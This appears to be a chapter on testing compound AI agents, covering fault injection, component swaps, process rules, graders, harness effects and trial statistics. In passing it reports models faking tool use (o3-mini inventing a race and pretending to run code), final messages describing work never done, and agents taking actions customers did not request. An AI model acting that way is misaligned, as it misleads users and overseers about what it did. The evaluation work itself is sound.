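Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, test a working product, an agent that takes food and drink orders, by dividing its software into layers and giving each layer its own test set. They call these sets slices, but nearly all of them check a single layer rather than a customer's complete path.

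The suite has 238 baseline cases in 23 sets. Of these, 225 run without calling a language model and take 2.39 seconds in total. The other 13 are older end-to-end cases. A live conversation with the same agent takes a median of 73 seconds, so developers can run the layer tests after every code change but could not do the same with a large set of conversations. The software blocks a change if any set's pass rate falls below its recorded baseline, which is 100% for every set that has cases.

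To find out whether the sets could locate a fault, Zhang and colleagues broke one layer at a time and ran the suite again. They did this for seven layers:

| Injected fault | Fall in the matching set | Fall over all 238 cases | Sets affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never escalates a request | 50.0 points (8 of 16 cases) | 4.6 points | 2 |
| The intent layer returns no signals | 25.0 points (5 of 20) | 4.2 points | 2 |
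| The defence scan lets everything through | 63.2 points (12 of 19) | 5.0 points | 1 |
| The agent never rejects out-of-scope requests | 36.4 points (4 of 11) | 1.7 points | 1 |
| The rewriting layer changes nothing | 80.0 points (12 of 15) | 5.9 points | 3 |
| The planning layer produces no sub-goals | 90.9 points (10 of 11) | 5.9 points | 2 |
| The ontology layer recognises nothing | 95.2 points (20 of 21) | 26.5 points | 9 |

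The ontology layer matches the customer's words to items in the catalogue, and many other layers use its output. Breaking it therefore caused failures in nine sets, and 43 of the 63 failed cases were outside its own set. The effects of the other six faults stayed mostly within one layer.

### How an average hides a broken component

For those six faults, the overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, while the rate in the matching set fell by 25 to 91. Zhang and colleagues call this masking, and the arithmetic is simple. The defence fault caused 12 new failures, all of them in the defence set:

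12 / 19 = 63.2%, but 12 / 238 = 5.0%.

The 19 defence cases make up 8% of the suite, so the overall rate could not have fallen by more than 8 points even if all of them had failed. Adding cases for other layers would make the fall even smaller.

Zhang and colleagues argue that someone watching a dashboard could dismiss a 5-point fall as noise. That is a real danger with live tests, where scores vary from run to run, but less so with their own suite, which gives the same result every time and lists the failed cases. A developer who saw the pass rate drop from 100% to 98.3% would know that four cases had failed and could look them up.

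Their better evidence for masking in live use comes from a fix to the product. The agent had sometimes placed orders that customers had not confirmed. The fix overcorrected, and for a time the agent failed to place the order in about half of the rounds where a customer had explicitly confirmed it. Human reviewers found the problem, but the overall score from a language model that judged live conversations barely changed.

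The rule that a confirmed order must go through belongs to the routing layer, and the routing set has no cases. The ordering agent's suite gives the set a null score and lists it as uncovered. Many test programs would leave an empty set out of the average, where nobody would notice it was missing, or show it as 100% because nothing in it had failed. Three other sets, all for memory or personalisation, also have null scores. Two more have one and three cases, and the suite flags them as too small.

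A null score shows that a test set is empty, but not that it has too few cases. Zhang and colleagues also took two real faults that developers had already fixed, put them back into the code and ran the suite. No set's score changed, which they present as correct because the suite does not test the affected behaviour. But one of the faults made the agent reject legitimate questions about what it could do, and the suite does have a set for rejecting out-of-scope requests. That set has only 11 cases, and its score would have stayed at 100% rather than becoming null.

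### What the injected faults can establish

Zhang and colleagues wrote the defence set to check the defence layer, so it should fail when that layer stops working, and they say this part of the result is close to true by construction. The more informative finding is that most other sets' scores did not change. Among the 19 sets with cases, the matching set's score fell the most for five of the seven faults and second most for the other two. To get this result, the team had to start each pass with a fresh copy of the system, because leftover orders from earlier passes had made unrelated sets fail.

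They repeated the experiment on a version of the agent built for Starbucks in Singapore, with 16 new test cases. Scores on all seven matching sets fell by 50 to 100 points. Six of the faults affected no other set, but the ontology fault again affected others too. The overall score fell by 6 to 38 points this time, because the suite was so small that each set made up a much larger share of it. The second experiment supports the claim about locating faults, but not the claim about masking.

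The team chose all seven faults, and each one removes most or all of a layer's function. A more realistic mistake, such as a defence scan that misses one kind of message, might cause only one test case to fail, or none. Only the two restored faults came from real development, and the suite missed both.

The team recorded the baseline from the agent's existing behaviour, so a perfect score shows only that the layer still does what it did before, which may have been wrong. The tests also cover only the parts of the agent that give a fixed answer without a language model. In the refund assistant, those parts would include the order-database tool and the code that blocks unapproved refunds. The planning and checking models need repeated live trials, and they probably account for most of the uncertainty.

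### Whether a better component makes a better system

Developers often replace a component because a new version scores higher on its own test set. This makes sense only if the improvement carries over to the whole system. Chen and colleagues, in their work on choosing a model for each module, state the assumption formally. Let f be the assignment of models to modules, z a task and p_i(f, z) the performance of module i on that task. They assume that the performance of the system is

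p(f, z) = h(p_1(f, z), …, p_L(f, z)),

where L is the number of modules and h is monotone, so that raising any p_i never makes the result worse.

A developer can build the best system by choosing the best model for each module in turn if two conditions hold. First, a better model in one module must not make any other module worse. Second, if one model does at least as well as another in a given module, it must do so whatever models the other modules use.

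The assumption has limited support. Chen and colleagues compare the modules to the processor and memory of a computer, where a better part usually makes a better machine. They also test a search method derived from the assumption. On six tasks, it found combinations that beat the best single model by 5 to 70 points. But a search can find good combinations even if the assumption fails for some of them. The experiments also used only ten models, all from 2024 or earlier.

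The same experiments show how an improvement to one module can go unnoticed. When both modules of the two-part table system started with GPT-4o mini, replacing either model alone did not improve the system's results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better at locating the sum, but GPT-4o mini still got the sum wrong. The assumption holds here, since nothing got worse, but a developer who tested only the complete system after each replacement would have rejected a model that belongs in the best combination.

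The assumption fails when developers have tuned two components to each other. Suppose the shop's old retriever put the most relevant passage first, so the developers wrote a prompt telling the planning model to apply the first passage. A new retriever finds the right clause for 93 queries in 100, up from 84, but returns passages in the order they appear in the policy. The retriever has improved by its own contract, but the planning model now applies the wrong clause more often, and the assistant as a whole may get worse.

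This problem is older than language models. According to *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), a study of layered defences against malicious instructions, Sculley and colleagues reported in 2015 that improving one model in an entangled system can lower the whole system's accuracy. *QUIVER* (2026), a framework for tracing how variation spreads through a system, describes a recent example from a document search product in which a reranker sorted the search results before a language model wrote the answer. Tests of the reranker alone would have shown it working correctly, but when the team removed it, the answers improved and varied less between runs. This is a single case, and *QUIVER* does not report the size of the improvement.

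Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, ran a more controlled test on simulated shop requests. Their system used four language-model calls to rewrite the request, plan, choose the tool and write the reply. The tool-choosing module contributed most to failures. But when they added five corrected examples to its prompt, the system's failure score rose for two of the three models and hardly changed for the third. Adding examples to the rewriting module instead lowered the score for all three, although each drop on its own could be due to chance.

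Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules adapt to the typical errors of earlier ones, so correcting those errors disrupts the later modules. One of their own results counts against this. When they replaced the tool choice with an ideal answer, the failure score fell sharply for both models they tested, so the last module coped well with an input that had none of the usual errors. It seems at least as likely that the five examples sometimes led the module to choose the wrong tool. The test covered only the first action in each of 111 tasks, all in one domain, and Yoon and Kim acknowledge that they have not established the cause.

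### Swapping two components

An evaluator can test for this kind of dependence by running all four combinations of two old and two new components on the same cases. The invented figures below show how often the refund assistant succeeds with each retriever and each version of the planning model's prompt:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old retriever | 80% | 82% |
| New retriever | 74% | 91% |

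With the old prompt, the new retriever lowers the success rate by 6 points. With the new prompt, it raises the rate by 9. The difference between those two effects is the interaction:

(91 − 82) − (74 − 80) = 15 points.

The interaction would be zero if the two components did not affect each other's value. A team that tried only the new retriever would discard it, even though the best system includes it.

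With 200 independent trials per combination, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 5 points for the interaction and 4 for the fall from 80% to 74%. The interaction is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the fall might be. About 1,000 trials per combination would reduce the standard error of the fall to 2 points. Confirming the fall matters because only a real fall contradicts monotonicity, whereas an interaction can also appear when both changes help but their benefits overlap.

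Improvements to systems that search documents and then answer questions often seem to overlap. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) separately measured the gains in search quality from three changes to such a system. The gains added up to 46.6%, but a system with all three changes improved by only 17.2%. Across 17 combinations of changes, the actual gain fell short of the predicted gain by between 7% and 72%, with a median of 41%. In the main example, two of the changes partly overlapped in filtering the results, so the second had less to improve.

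Gains in faithfulness, meaning how well the retrieved documents support the answer, did roughly add up. But some changes improved the search and hurt faithfulness, or the reverse, so a swap can look good or bad depending on what the evaluator measures. The result can also depend on the number of documents. The design that led on small collections was 13.7% behind on search quality with 200,000 documents. A shop with 40 pages of policy should test the swap on those pages and score the refund decisions, since a better search helps the customer only if it leads to the right decision.

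Swapping a component also has to leave the rest of the system unchanged. Levy and colleagues gave each stage a fixed format for its inputs and outputs and wrote automated tests to confirm that switching one component did not alter the settings of another. Without such tests, a change in the result might come from a setting that was changed by accident.

Many companies run only half of the two-by-two. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (Prasad and Arora, 2026) reports that teams at Salesforce replace one model, such as the one used for retrieval, and keep the rest fixed. The paper, which is the company's own account, credits this with cutting the time for an improvement from two or three weeks to two or three days. The method is sound for deciding whether a new component helps the current system, but it cannot show whether the component would help after a change to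 a neighbouring one.

Swapping a component for another measures its contribution better than removing it does. Without a retriever, the planning model would receive no policy, which never happens in normal use, and the resulting errors would make the retriever look more valuable than it is. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* notes that researchers in statistics and in the study of neural networks have reached the same conclusion. Replacing the retriever with a basic keyword search would be a fairer comparison. Removal is the right test when the shop is considering running without the component, as the team with the reranker was.

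### A component that acts in only some cases

Some components do nothing in most trials. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used 50 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a public benchmark, to study small programs that check an agent's commands against an airline's policy before a tool carries them out. The benchmark's airline tools will carry out a well-formed command to cancel a non-refundable booking, even though the policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong and no tool had returned an error.

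Their four checks cover cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers and changes to records that the agent has not read. Each check reads the proposed command and the database, then allows the command or rejects it with a reason. After a rejection, the agent can try something else. With GPT-4o mini as the agent and five trials per task, the checks raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second experiment with 15 new trials per task found nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

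Most of the gain came from the tasks where a check rejected at least one command:

| Tasks | Without checks | With checks | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 tasks where a check acted | 18 of 130 (13.8%) | 43 of 130 (33.1%) | 25 |
| 24 tasks where none acted | 56 of 120 (46.7%) | 62 of 120 (51.7%) | 6 |

The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −5.0 to +14.2 points). We would expect this pattern if the checks caused the improvement, since a check that never rejects anything cannot change the result. The division is imperfect because Reddy and colleagues sorted the tasks by what happened in the runs with checks, and a few tasks might fall into a different group if those runs were repeated.

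A component's score on its own test did not predict its value to the system. The check on passenger numbers was right all nine times it rejected a command, yet the success rate rose by 4 points when Reddy and colleagues removed it from a larger group of five checks. The baggage check was wrong in 40 of its 42 rejections. The success rate fell only when they removed the cancellation check, which was right in all 161 of its rejections. They conclude that this check produced almost all of the 12.4-point gain, but removing it lowered the success rate by only 2 points. Other checks may have stopped some of the same cancellations, and changes of a few points could also be noise.

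An agent can still fail a task after a check correctly rejects its command. In one task, a check kept rejecting the agent's command and the agent kept trying, so it failed all five trials. Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks from the same policy that the tasks test and did not try them on new tasks. Part of the benefit may come from the reason given with each rejection, which works as a hint.

GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and stronger models break the policy less often. With GPT-5.2, the checks acted in 18 tasks instead of 26, and the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Nobody has repeated that experiment, and the confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. A check can also stop helping when a neighbouring component changes. Adding checks brought no improvement in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse most forbidden commands.

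An evaluator should therefore report how often a component acts as well as how much it helps when it does. On eight tasks chosen because they contained many policy violations, the airline checks raised the success rate by 30 points, more than twice the gain on all 50 tasks. Now suppose the refund assistant gets a new check for duplicate refunds, which acts in one in 20 eligible refund requests. Those requests make up 24% of all conversations, so the check acts in 1.2% of conversations and can raise the overall success rate by at most 1.2 points. That gain would be hard to see in an average, even if the check stopped every duplicate payment.

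## Running the whole system on each slice

The evaluator has to run the complete assistant on the cases in each slice, usually several times per case, and grade every run, because component tests cannot show how often customers get the right result.

### One trial from start to finish

For the customer whose lamp arrived broken, the harness loads the starting state before the trial: a delivered order for a $40 lamp, the policy documents, an empty customer memory and a fixed date. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same tools, memory and guardrails, and to isolate the test so that it cannot affect live services. For the shop, this means using the real chat interface with a copy of the order database and a payment service that records refunds without sending money.

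Testers also need something to play the customer, and they often use a second language model. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) presents τ-Banking, a set of 97 customer-service tasks for a fictional bank. The simulated customer follows written rules at the moments that affect the grade and improvises the rest. For example, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer says that one has turned up in a jacket pocket.

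A simulated customer can make a test too easy. Shi and colleagues warn that many simulators give away what should happen next. If the lamp customer's instructions include the correct refund, the customer may ask for exactly $40, and the assistant never has to work out the amount. The simulated customer should also do whatever a real one would have to do. If the shop requires a photograph of the damage, the customer should send one only when the assistant asks. According to *DuplexWorld* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, success rates in τ²-bench fell by 18 to 25 points when agents had to guide a user instead of acting alone.

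When the conversation ends, the harness compares the database with the expected final state, which here is one new $40 refund for the lamp and no other change. Checking for other changes matters because Sierra, the company behind the τ benchmarks, found that many models complete the right actions and then add some the customer did not request, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to the requested card replacement.

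The harness then searches the trajectory for forbidden steps, since the database can end up correct even when the system took one. For example, the planning model might have opened another customer's order before finding the right one, or promised a voucher that the shop does not offer.

Some slices need an extra check because doing nothing leaves the database in the expected state. An assistant that crashed at the first message would issue no refund, so it would pass the database check for every ineligible request. The ineligible-refund slice therefore also requires the reply to give the correct reason for refusing the refund.

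### Checking the route without prescribing it

An evaluator could compare the trajectory with a reference run an expert has written. Suppose the expert finds the order, searches the policy, gets the refund approved, issues it and replies. An assistant that searches the policy before it finds the order would fail this comparison, although its route is just as good. Singapore AISI considers matching exact sequences appropriate for predefined workflows but potentially misleading for open-ended agents, which may reach the right goal by another path.

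Process rules avoid the problem by including only the constraints that matter. For example, one rule might require the checking model to approve a refund before the assistant sends the command for that refund, and another might require the assistant to tell the customer the result after every refund command. Any route that satisfies both rules passes, however many searches it includes.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give a language for writing such rules so that a program can check them. It builds on linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every point in the run" and F means "now or at some later point", so the rule about telling the customer becomes

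G(refund → F confirm).

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score of a trajectory is

C = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

If the approval rule has a weight of 3 and the confirmation rule a weight of 1, an assistant that pays without approval but tells the customer scores 0.25. One that gets approval but doesn't tell the customer scores 0.75. The score helps to compare versions of a system, but an unapproved payment should fail the trial whatever the score. Otherwise, with enough minor rules, an assistant could make unapproved payments and still score well.

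Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure at five levels of difficulty, with 360 runs per model in each setting. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names such as "tool_a", so outside knowledge was no help. Four of the models show how far correct answers and compliance can diverge:

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance score | Checks on overall order passed |
|---|---|---|---|
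| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 0.909 | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 0.735 | 15.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 0.831 | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 0.874 | 68.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always got the answer right but failed most checks on the order of its calls. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of these failures to shortcuts, such as making several calls at once instead of in sequence. Whether these shortcuts matter depends on the task. Their language can express loose rules, but in this benchmark they derived each task's rules from a single reference run. The scores therefore still partly depend on a prescribed trajectory, and they do not separate harmful departures from harmless ones.

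A second experiment gives better evidence that a system can answer correctly without following the required process. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where functions and classes were defined in 16 public Python projects, and gave them tools to read the files. Every name, file path and number in an answer had to appear in a tool result. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly, but none of those answers met this requirement. The models were probably recalling the code from training, since the share of correct answers under that prompt fell from 52.0% to 24.0% as the projects became less popular. However, popular projects may also differ in size and complexity. The refund assistant could likewise recall a common 30-day return period instead of looking up the shop's policy, and nobody would notice until the shop changed its deadline to 14 days.

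A refusal automatically satisfies the rule about supported answers because it contains no names to verify. Most of the improvement under a stricter prompt came from refusals.

A program can also enforce some rules during the run, as the shop's code does when it blocks unapproved refunds. But a program can't tell that the assistant has failed to inform the customer until the run ends. In the arithmetic tasks, blocking a call with a warning raised compliance for five of the seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which improved from 0.596 to 0.867. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule helped less, and three models scored lower than they had without enforcement. A shop that plans to use enforcement should therefore test the assistant with it on.

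Developers can also train on the score. When Elkoussy and Perez made compliance half of the training reward for a small model, its share of correct answers on the benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. Evaluating such a model requires cases that the training did not cover, which Elkoussy and Perez had for part of their benchmark.

### Checklists for longer investigations

Formal rules work well for checking commands and their order but less well for questions such as whether an agent relied on an outdated page. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checklist of yes-or-no questions, which a language model answers after reading the full trajectory. The paper includes 99 questions for 15 tasks from GAIA, a public benchmark for general assistants, and 34 for five new tasks.

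In one new task, an agent must work out how many points Formula 1 drivers older than 28 scored in a particular race. Its work is checked with 12 questions, including whether it looked up the race calendar and whether it used a program to add the points. An agent running on GPT-4.1 found the right answer but added the points itself, and its weighted compliance score was 84 out of 100. The agent on GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but made a reasoning error about the drivers and got the answer wrong. The agent on o3-mini, which skipped the calendar, invented the next race and pretended to run code, scored 25.

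| Model | Compliance, new tasks | Correct, new tasks | Compliance, GAIA | Correct, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 4 of 5 | 82.6 | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.6 | 3 of 5 | 70.2 | 5 of 15 |
| o3-mini | 39.7 | 2 of 5 | 44.3 | 6 of 15 |

o3-mini solved one more GAIA task than GPT-4.1-mini, despite much lower compliance. A difference of one task means very little, and Gritta and colleagues present the work as a small feasibility study. The gap in compliance is more convincing because it is large and appears in both sets. Someone choosing between the two models on GAIA answers alone would have no reason to avoid o3-mini, even though it fakes its tool use.

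A checklist can prescribe a trajectory if its questions are too specific. Most of the Formula 1 questions allow any of several tools, but the last one requires the system to use a program to add five small numbers. Gritta and colleagues concede that people may disagree about that requirement. They also recommend giving more weight to the steps that carry the most risk, which only someone who knows the application can identify.

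### Programs, judges and people as graders

Exact checks by a program give the same verdict every time. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), a program can grade all but one of the τ-Banking tasks without a model judge. Exact checks give wrong verdicts when the expected result is wrong or too narrow. If the shop allows refunds to the original card or as store credit, but the expected state lists only the card, the program will fail every assistant that correctly offers credit.

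A task may also leave out something the grader requires. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of a task that never mentions the file path where the grader will look for the answer, so the test measures how well the agent guesses. To catch such errors, Shi and colleagues had two people who had not written the tasks check every expected result and work through at least one valid route by hand. After the experiments, they went through the trajectories again to look for unintended shortcuts. Published benchmarks can still need repairs. Victor Barres, a co-author of *τ-Knowledge*, writes that τ³-bench, the March 2026 release that added the banking tasks, also includes task fixes from the community.

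Model judges can grade things that a program cannot, such as whether a reply misleads the customer, but their quality varies. GPT-4.1 agreed with human graders on 95.6% of the GAIA checklist questions and 98.1% of the new ones, while o3-mini agreed on 91.3% and only 74.1%. Gritta and colleagues noticed that verdicts varied more when a question was ambiguous. The judge also has to see the tool calls, because an agent's final message may describe work the agent never did.

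A high rate of agreement can be misleading when most cases get the same verdict. Elkoussy and Perez compared their rule about supported answers with a judge running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the two agreed on 77.6% of trajectories. But the rule accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge accepted 6.4%, so unrelated verdicts would have agreed on

0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 = 75.4%.

Cohen's kappa between the rule and the judge was 0.09, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the judge treated their rule as necessary but not sufficient. The figures fit that explanation poorly, because they imply that the rule rejected about 60% of the answers the judge accepted. Without human verdicts on the same answers, it is hard to know which grader was wrong.

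Human review is the most reliable method, according to Singapore AISI, but it is too slow for thousands of trials. El Filali and Bedar point out that people choosing between two answers may favour the longer or more assertive one over the more accurate one. Checking a specific fact against the record leaves less room for this bias.

For the refund assistant, a program should check the database and the order of commands, and a model judge could check whether the reply gives the correct reason. People should then review a random sample of trials, including passes, because they won't find the trials that the judge wrongly passed if they read only the failures.

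### One model under two harnesses

The harness determines what a model can see and remember during a trial, which can greatly affect its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026, the organisation that runs it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for the model. The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings as well, but the gap is just as striking when the setting stays the same:

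| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with reasoning switched off under the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort under the Standard harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with its provider's own features, so neither score is more "real" than the other.

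Comparing two models is misleading when their scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for evaluating the whole system with its built-in tools, but acknowledge that the result then depends on the harness around the model. This dependence makes it harder to rank models, but it is less of a problem for the shop, which will run one particular arrangement and needs to know how well it works. The test harness should therefore handle context, retries and time limits exactly as the live assistant does, and the report should record those settings beside the score. Terminal-Bench,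 a benchmark of computer tasks, labels results with both the model and the harness, for example "Fable 5 in Claude Code", where Claude Code is the harness.

A harness can also give the system answers to the test. The Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed all of one agent's results in December 2025 because the examples in the agent's instructions included cases from the test set. Other harness faults make a good system look bad. Before blaming the assistant for failures, the evaluator can check that the harness passes a correct sequence of commands and replies and fails an agent that does nothing.

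### Success once and success every time

Suppose the assistant succeeds on a case with probability p, and the trials are independent. In k trials,

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

P(success every time) = p^k.

If a system succeeds on each independent run with probability p = 0.9, then in k = 8 runs it will almost certainly succeed at least once, but the probability that it succeeds every time is only 0.9^8, or 43%.

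Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits tasks where the successful attempt can be identified, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. A customer asking for a refund can't choose among several attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, to measure consistency in customer service. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

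To estimate pass^k for a case with c successes in n trials, the evaluator calculates

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial passed. With nine successes in ten trials, the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%. With ten successes it is 100%. These jumps make the estimate for a single case very rough, but if the true success rate is 90%, the estimates average out at the correct 43%.

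Two slices with the same average success rate can have different pass^k. If every case succeeds 90% of the time, pass^8 is 43%. If nine cases in ten always succeed and the tenth always fails, the average and pass^8 are both 90%. In the second situation, the shop can find the kind of request that fails and send it to staff.

Results on τ-Banking look more like the second situation. When Shi and colleagues tested leading models in early 2026, the best configuration, which used GPT-5.2, succeeded in 25.5% of trials, and no configuration solved more than 13.4% of the tasks in all four attempts. If all tasks had been equally hard, a configuration with a 25.5% success rate would have solved only about 0.4% of them in all four attempts. The models were therefore fairly dependable on a small group of tasks and poor on most of the rest.

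Scores have since risen. A later update from Sierra put the best success rate at about 37%, and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, now lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%. Some of the increase may come from differences in how each organisation ran the tests. If 51.3% is the average success rate per trial, pass^4 could be anywhere from 7% (if all tasks are equally hard) to 51% (if the model always solves the same half). On a cleaned version of the older airline tasks, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5% and a separate consistency score of 0.84 out of 1.

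### How much a slice's score could be off by chance

Suppose the assistant passes 19 of 20 independent trials in the eligible-refund slice, each on a different case. The observed rate p̂ is 95%, but the true rate could be quite a bit lower. The simplest margin of error gives a range of 85% to 105%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%:

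(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With n = 20 trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 76% to 99%. A shop that needs 90% of eligible refunds to go through could not yet conclude that the assistant is good enough.

Even a perfect score leaves uncertainty about the failure rate. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 independent trials is (1 − q)^60. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 4.9%, which is therefore the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this bound.

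| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The number of trials a slice needs depends on how serious its failures are. If customers request 1,500 address changes a month, 60 trials without a failure cannot rule out about 70 mistakes a month, any of which could send a parcel to a stranger's home. For order status questions, the shop might accept that much uncertainty. These bounds also assume that the test cases resemble real requests, and no formula can correct for test cases that are easier than real ones.

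### Trials that fail together

Evaluators often run each case several times and then count every run as independent evidence. Suppose the eligible-refund slice has 20 cases and the evaluator runs each one ten times. Some cases are harder than others, so runs of the same case tend to pass or fail together, and the 200 runs provide less information than 200 different cases would.

The within-group correlation ρ measures how alike the results for one case are. It is 0 if knowing the case does not help to predict the result and 1 if all runs of a case have the same result. For groups of m trials, the effective number of trials is

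n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With n = 200, m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size is 200/3.7, or about 54. At a success rate of 90%, the standard error is 4.1 points, compared with 2.1 points if all 200 observations were treated as independent.

This happens even when the harness isolates every trial perfectly, because the cases still differ in difficulty. Running the same 20 cases 100 times each would raise the effective number only from 54 to 65, while adding new cases would help much more.

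A simple way to get a realistic margin of error is to calculate the pass rate for each case and treat the 20 rates as the data. If several cases come from one template, the pass rate should be calculated for each template instead. For example, the 360 runs per setting in *AgentLTL* come from 12 templates, so they probably provide much less information than 360 unrelated tests would.

Measuring consistency still requires repeated trials. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents build customer-facing agents, ran each of its 53 tasks only once because of the computing cost. Those results can be averaged across tasks, but as the paper acknowledges, they cannot show how much the results for one task vary between attempts. For the refund assistant, a reasonable compromise would be to run many cases three or four times each, and to run cases with mixed results more times.

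### False alarms from many slices

The more slices an evaluator tests, the more likely it is that one of them looks bad by chance. Suppose the shop's catalogue grows to 20 slices and the assistant's true success rate is 90% on each one. With 20 independent trials per slice, there is a 94% chance that at least one slice scores 80% or lower. A team that looks only at the worst score will probably spend time on a weakness that doesn't exist.

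The same thing happens when the team compares a new version of the assistant with the old one. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and nothing has really changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent comparisons is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which leaves 0.25% for each slice. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but it also hides real problems. If a slice falls from 95 passes in 100 to 85 in 100, a change at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time. That would raise an alarm if only one slice were tested, but not after the correction.

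Running new trials is often better. The team can retest any slice whose result falls below the 5% threshold, using new cases, and raise the alarm only if the drop appears again. If nothing has changed, this reduces the chance of a false alarm across all 20 slices to about 5%, and only the flagged slices need extra trials. The team has to judge the second round separately, because it chose the slice for its bad first result, and pooling the two rounds would bias the new estimate toward a drop.

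Forbidden side effects need no such correction. If the harness is working properly and the database shows even one duplicate refund, the assistant has paid a customer twice, and the team should look for the cause.

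## Finding the component behind a failure

People who ask where a failed trial went wrong may be looking for the first wrong step, the step that made failure unavoidable, or the component whose repair would have prevented the failure. These can be three different places in the same run.

Suppose a customer writes that a $120 chair "looks wrong" in her living room and asks to return it 45 days after delivery. The chair isn't damaged, so the 30-day limit applies and the refund assistant should refuse. Instead, the run goes like this:

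| Step | Component | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy retriever | Returns the 90-day clause for damaged items but misses the 30-day clause for unwanted ones |
| 2 | Planning model | Takes "looks wrong" to mean a defect and proposes a refund because the chair arrived damaged |
| 3 | Checking model | Approves, since a damaged item qualifies on day 45 |
| 4 | Order-database tool | Records the refund, which the assistant cannot reverse |

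Failure becomes unavoidable at step 4, although the database tool does what its contract requires. The retriever makes the first error, but fixing it would not have prevented the refund, because the planning model would still have reported damage. A planning model that interpreted the message correctly would have ruled out the damage clause and searched the policy again.

A developer can learn from these answers that the retriever will probably miss the same clause in other cases, that the planning model caused this failure, and that any extra safeguard has to act before step 4.

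Researchers differ on which mistake to look for. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a "decisive error" as a mistake whose correction would turn the failed run into a success, or the earliest such mistake if there are several. The definition assumes that every action after the correction is also correct. Taken literally, this assumption nearly always makes the first mistake decisive, so the retriever would get the blame for the chair. But if the planning model continued as it normally does, correcting the retriever would not change the outcome.

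In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) searched failed customer-service runs on τ-bench for the step that made failure unavoidable. This was the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. Most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up while the task was still possible.

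### Comparing a run with a disturbed copy

*SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) estimates each component's share of failures without requiring the right answers. It changes an input in a way that should not affect the result and looks for components whose outputs change anyway.

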